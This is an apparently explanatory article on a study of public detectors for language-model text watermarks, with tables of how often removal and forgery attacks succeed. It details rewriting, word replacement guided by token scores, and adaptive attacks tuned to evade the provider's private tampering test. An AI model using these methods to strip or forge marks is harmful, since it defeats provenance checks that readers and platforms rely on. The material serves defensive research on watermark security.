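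Most of the tests use a watermark called Gumbel-max. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. The software picks the candidate with the largest $r^{1/p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that candidate. Suppose "cat" has a 70% probability and an $r$ of 0.5, while "dog" has a 30% probability and an $r$ of 0.9. Since $0.5^{1/0.7}$ is 0.37 and $0.9^{1/0.3}$ is 0.70, the software picks "dog". Averaged over all possible keys, it picks "cat" exactly 70% of the time, so the method does not favour any word overall.

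The detector calculates $r$ for each token and adds up $-\ln(1-r)$. A token with $r = 0.5$ scores 0.7, and one with $r = 0.9$ scores 2.3. Tokens in unmarked text score 1 on average, so 360 of them should total about 360, with a standard deviation of 19. Marked text scores higher because the software tends to choose tokens with high $r$.

To test removal, Milis and colleagues had the open model Qwen2.5-7B answer 1,000 questions from a collection of Reddit posts, with answers averaging about 360 tokens. To test forgery, they started with 1,000 human answers averaging 220 tokens. The detector's threshold allowed one false positive in 1,000 unmarked texts. Attackers either had a smaller model rewrite the whole text or replaced up to a tenth of the words.

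The table gives the share of attacks that fooled a detector with only one key:

| Attack | Watermark | No detector | Yes or no | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rewriting | Gumbel-max | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by rewriting | Green list | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Removal by replacing words | Gumbel-max | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Removal by replacing words | Green list | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
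| Forgery by rewriting | Gumbel-max | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by rewriting | Green list | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Forgery by replacing words | Gumbel-max | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Forgery by replacing words | Green list | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

When an attacker can see token scores, rewriting removes the mark almost every time, and forgery reaches a 79% success rate on the green-list scheme. Milis and colleagues conclude that a provider should not publish a detector that reveals the whole mark this way.

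A yes-or-no answer helps the attacker much less. Forgery stays near chance, and removal by rewriting gains 4 to 11 percentage points across the four watermarks tested, which include versions with two keys. The attacker can stop as soon as the answer changes, so rewriting also damages the text slightly less. Each attempt requires a query, so a provider can restrict the attack by limiting queries.

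But the attackers used the yes-or-no answers only to decide when to stop. Milis and colleagues did not try a text version of the sensitivity attack on image watermarks, so their figures may understate what a patient attacker could learn.

A service that returns p-values reveals nearly as much as one that returns token scores. As with PVMark's exact counts, an attacker can compare the results for two nearly identical texts, in this case to estimate a single token's score. This takes at least twice as many queries as getting token scores directly, so limiting queries would help here too.

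### Two keys in one text

TextSeal, Meta's version of Gumbel-max, already has two keys. With a single key, the software would always pick the same token in the same circumstances, so TextSeal chooses one of two keys at random for each token to make the model's answers more varied. Milis and colleagues propose publishing a detector for one key and keeping the other key secret.

Milis and colleagues trace the idea to Hartung and Girod's 1997 video watermark, whose public key also contained only part of the secret. Keeping the rest hidden protects both watermarks. The researchers try to make forgeries recognisable to the provider, but do not claim that the mark is unforgeable.

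The detector does not know which key the software used for which token, so it scores every token under both. If $s_{\text{pub},t}$ and $s_{\text{priv},t}$ are the two scores of token $t$, the totals are

$$S_{\text{pub}} = \sum_t s_{\text{pub},t}, \qquad S_{\text{priv}} = \sum_t s_{\text{priv},t}, \qquad S_{\text{comb}} = \tfrac{1}{2} S_{\text{pub}} + \tfrac{1}{2} S_{\text{priv}}.$$

Outsiders see only the result for $S_{\text{pub}}$. The provider uses $S_{\text{comb}}$ for its own verdict.

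Splitting the signal makes the public detector weaker, because about half of the tokens look unmarked to it. At the threshold of 1 in 1,000, it missed 9.0% of unaltered marked texts, while the combined detector missed 1.7%. The difference is larger for short texts, most of which the public detector would miss. Given only the first 100 tokens of each answer, the public detector recognised 24.6% and the combined detector 57.7%. With Gemma-3-4B, a model whose word choices are more predictable, the figures were 1.6% and 6.4% at the same sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's choices are.

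### Comparing the two halves

Suppose somebody has used the public detector's scores to forge a mark in a text of six tokens, with these results:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public score | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Private score | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Difference | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 7.4 |

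An unmarked text of this length scores 6 on average under either key. It would reach the public total of 12.0 about 2% of the time and exceed the private total of 4.6 about 69% of the time. The combined score is 8.3, which an unmarked text would reach about 10% of the time.

The provider also calculates the difference between the two totals,

$$T = S_{\text{pub}} - S_{\text{priv}},$$

which is 7.4 here. In a text that nobody has tampered with, the two keys are interchangeable. If the text is marked, a fair coin decided which key chose each token, and if it is unmarked, neither key had any influence. Each token's difference is therefore just as likely to be positive as negative. Forgery with the public detector pushes $T$ up, and removal pushes it down.

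To judge whether 7.4 is unusually high, the provider uses a *sign-flip test*. The provider keeps the sizes of the six differences and computes the total for every combination of plus and minus signs, which gives 64 totals. Only two are at least 7.4, the real one and the one in which the −0.2 becomes positive. The probability of such a high total by chance is 2 in 64, or about 3%.

Six tokens could never meet a threshold of 1 in 1,000, because even the most extreme pattern has a probability of 1 in 64. A text of several hundred tokens has far too many patterns to try, so the software draws $R = 50{,}000$ of them at random and calculates

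$$p_{\text{forgery}} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random totals} \ge T}{1 + R}.$$

For removal, it counts the totals that are no higher than $T$. The test takes about 0.28 seconds, plus 0.04 seconds for the scores. The software must choose each key with equal probability when it generates the text, since otherwise one sign would be more likely than the other.

The provider first uses the combined score to decide whether a text is marked. It then tests marked texts for forgery and unmarked ones for removal. Swapping a token's two scores changes their difference but not their sum, so the first decision does not bias the second. If the provider used the public score for the first decision, it would select texts whose public score was high by chance and falsely call too many of them forgeries.

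Either test can wrongly flag an ordinary unmarked text, so the total false-alarm rate is about 2 in 1,000. If a university checked 10,000 essays written by people, it could expect about ten to look marked and another ten to look as if somebody had removed a mark. A genuine marked text that passes the first test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking forged. In a check of 5,992 such texts, the forgery test wrongly flagged 0.17%, or about ten texts, compared with an expected six.

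### How often the private half exposes tampering

Forgers with token scores can fool the public detector almost at will, but it is harder to fool both of the provider's tests. The table shows what happened when they replaced words in human answers:

| Limit on words replaced | Passed the public detector | Passed the combined test | Passed both private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
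| 10% | 56.3% | 22.8% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 99.3% | 84.9% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.0% |

The combined score usually stays below the threshold when the forger makes few changes, while making many creates a gap between the two halves that reveals the forgery. Forgery by rewriting followed the same pattern and passed both private tests in at most 23.1% of cases.

Luck helped in one of the successful forgeries, because the human answer already had an unusually high score before anyone changed it. Its combined p-value was 0.3%, and changing at most 5% of the words lowered it to 0.001%. The tampering test gave 0.8%, which was suspicious but above the threshold of 0.1%.

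Removal works differently because attackers can do well without a detector. When attackers could replace up to a tenth of the words, informed attackers, who had token scores, defeated both private tests in 32.4% of cases, and blind attackers did so in 6.7%. When they could replace up to a fifth, informed attackers succeeded in 2.9% of cases and blind attackers in 26.9%. At that limit, the informed attackers had pushed the public score so low that it no longer matched the private one.

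Blind rewriting was even more effective, removing the mark without detection in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.4% for rewriting guided by token scores at the same temperature. Someone willing to have another model rewrite the whole text therefore has little need for a public detector.

The split gave broadly similar protection with the green-list scheme, with SynthID-Text and on two other language models. Milis and colleagues also tested 17 languages, with fewer than 100 texts in each. On average, 19.8% of removals and 17.8% of forgeries succeeded against both private tests when attackers could replace up to a fifth of the words. Results varied considerably between languages, and in Hindi, where the mark was weak to begin with, 63.9% of removals succeeded.

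### Attackers who know about the second test

Those attackers ignored the tampering test. Milis and colleagues also studied attackers who adapt to it by moving the public score past the threshold, but not so far that the imbalance becomes obvious. When these attackers forged by replacing words, they passed both private tests in up to 44.7% of cases, compared with 18.8% for attackers unaware of the test who had the same limit on words replaced. When they forged by rewriting, they still succeeded in at most 5.9% of cases.

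Careful rewriting removed the mark without detection in up to 98.7% of cases, compared with 80.7% for blind rewriting at the same temperature. Milis and colleagues call this a slight advantage. The 18-point gap seems larger than that, but blind attackers closed most of it by rewriting more freely at a higher temperature, where they succeeded 93.3% of the time with about the same damage to the text.

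These adaptive attacks need a p-value or token scores to show how far the text has moved past the threshold. Attackers who saw only yes-or-no answers could keep editing for a while after the answer changed, but they removed the mark less often than blind attackers who made all the allowed edits, though they also damaged the text less. The tampering test flagged none of these removals, because edits made without scores weaken both halves equally.

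For the same reason, the test does not recognise ordinary paraphrasing. Milis and colleagues tried to fix this by making the public key depend on the previous ten tokens and the private key on the previous three. Paraphrasing then damages the public half faster, which creates a gap. But the combined score also falls, and the overall result was worse. With about 300 tokens of mildly rewritten text, 89.5% of removals escaped both tests, compared with 75.2% when both keys depended on three tokens.

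Longer text helped much more. With the original design and the same mild rewriting, the share of removals that escaped detection fell from 75.2% at about 300 tokens to 10.3% at 1,500 and 0.2% at 3,000. Paraphrasing therefore hides the origin of a short answer much more reliably than that of a long report. Length helps less against more thorough rewriting, and at a higher temperature 14.8% of removals still escaped at 3,000 tokens.

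An attacker can also forge the watermark without a detector, by collecting many marked texts and estimating the watermark's rule from word statistics. These texts contain both halves of the mark, so the forgery raises both scores and creates no imbalance. The forgery worked on most texts when the keys depended on two preceding tokens, but on at most 3% when they depended on three.

### Who has to trust the private verdict

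Milis and colleagues conclude that a public detector creates a real but bounded liability for the provider, and that detection could therefore be public. They say someone who receives an email could then check whether a personal AI agent wrote it, and a platform could recognise marked text without an agreement with the provider.

Their results support the conclusion better for removal than for forgery. A public detector adds little to an attacker's ability to remove marks from short texts, because blind rewriting already removes most of them. But with the detector, forgery from scratch goes from nearly impossible to succeeding up to 45% of the time against the provider's own tests.

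The risk also depends on what the provider publishes. Milis and colleagues expect a realistic public detector to answer only yes or no, and suggest limiting queries or giving random answers near the threshold. These defenses work only if the detector stays on a server that the provider or a trusted host controls. A platform that wants to run the public half independently needs the key. This is the most convenient kind of public detector, but it also helps forgers most, because anyone with the key can calculate every token's score.

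Four of the five researchers were affiliated with Meta, and they measure liability from the provider's side. The provider can use its private test to reject a forgery, but a newspaper would have only the public detector. If the forger had token scores and could replace a fifth of the words, that detector would almost always return a positive result. The newspaper would then have to ask the provider for the result of the private test and trust the answer.

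A provider whose model wrote something embarrassing could claim that the private test had shown the text to be a forgery, and nobody without the private key could disprove this. Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the full detector to regulators, investigators, social media platforms and plagiarism services. Outsiders could then ask a licensee, rather than the provider, to test a text, but every licensee would have to keep the private key secret.

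Signatures embedded in text need no private verdict, but ordinary editing breaks them. A protocol like VOW's might work better because it would let a court calculate the private score with the provider's help and check that the provider had used the key it committed to. Milis and colleagues do not propose this. The provider would also have to limit such checks, since each one would reveal the private scores of the text checked.
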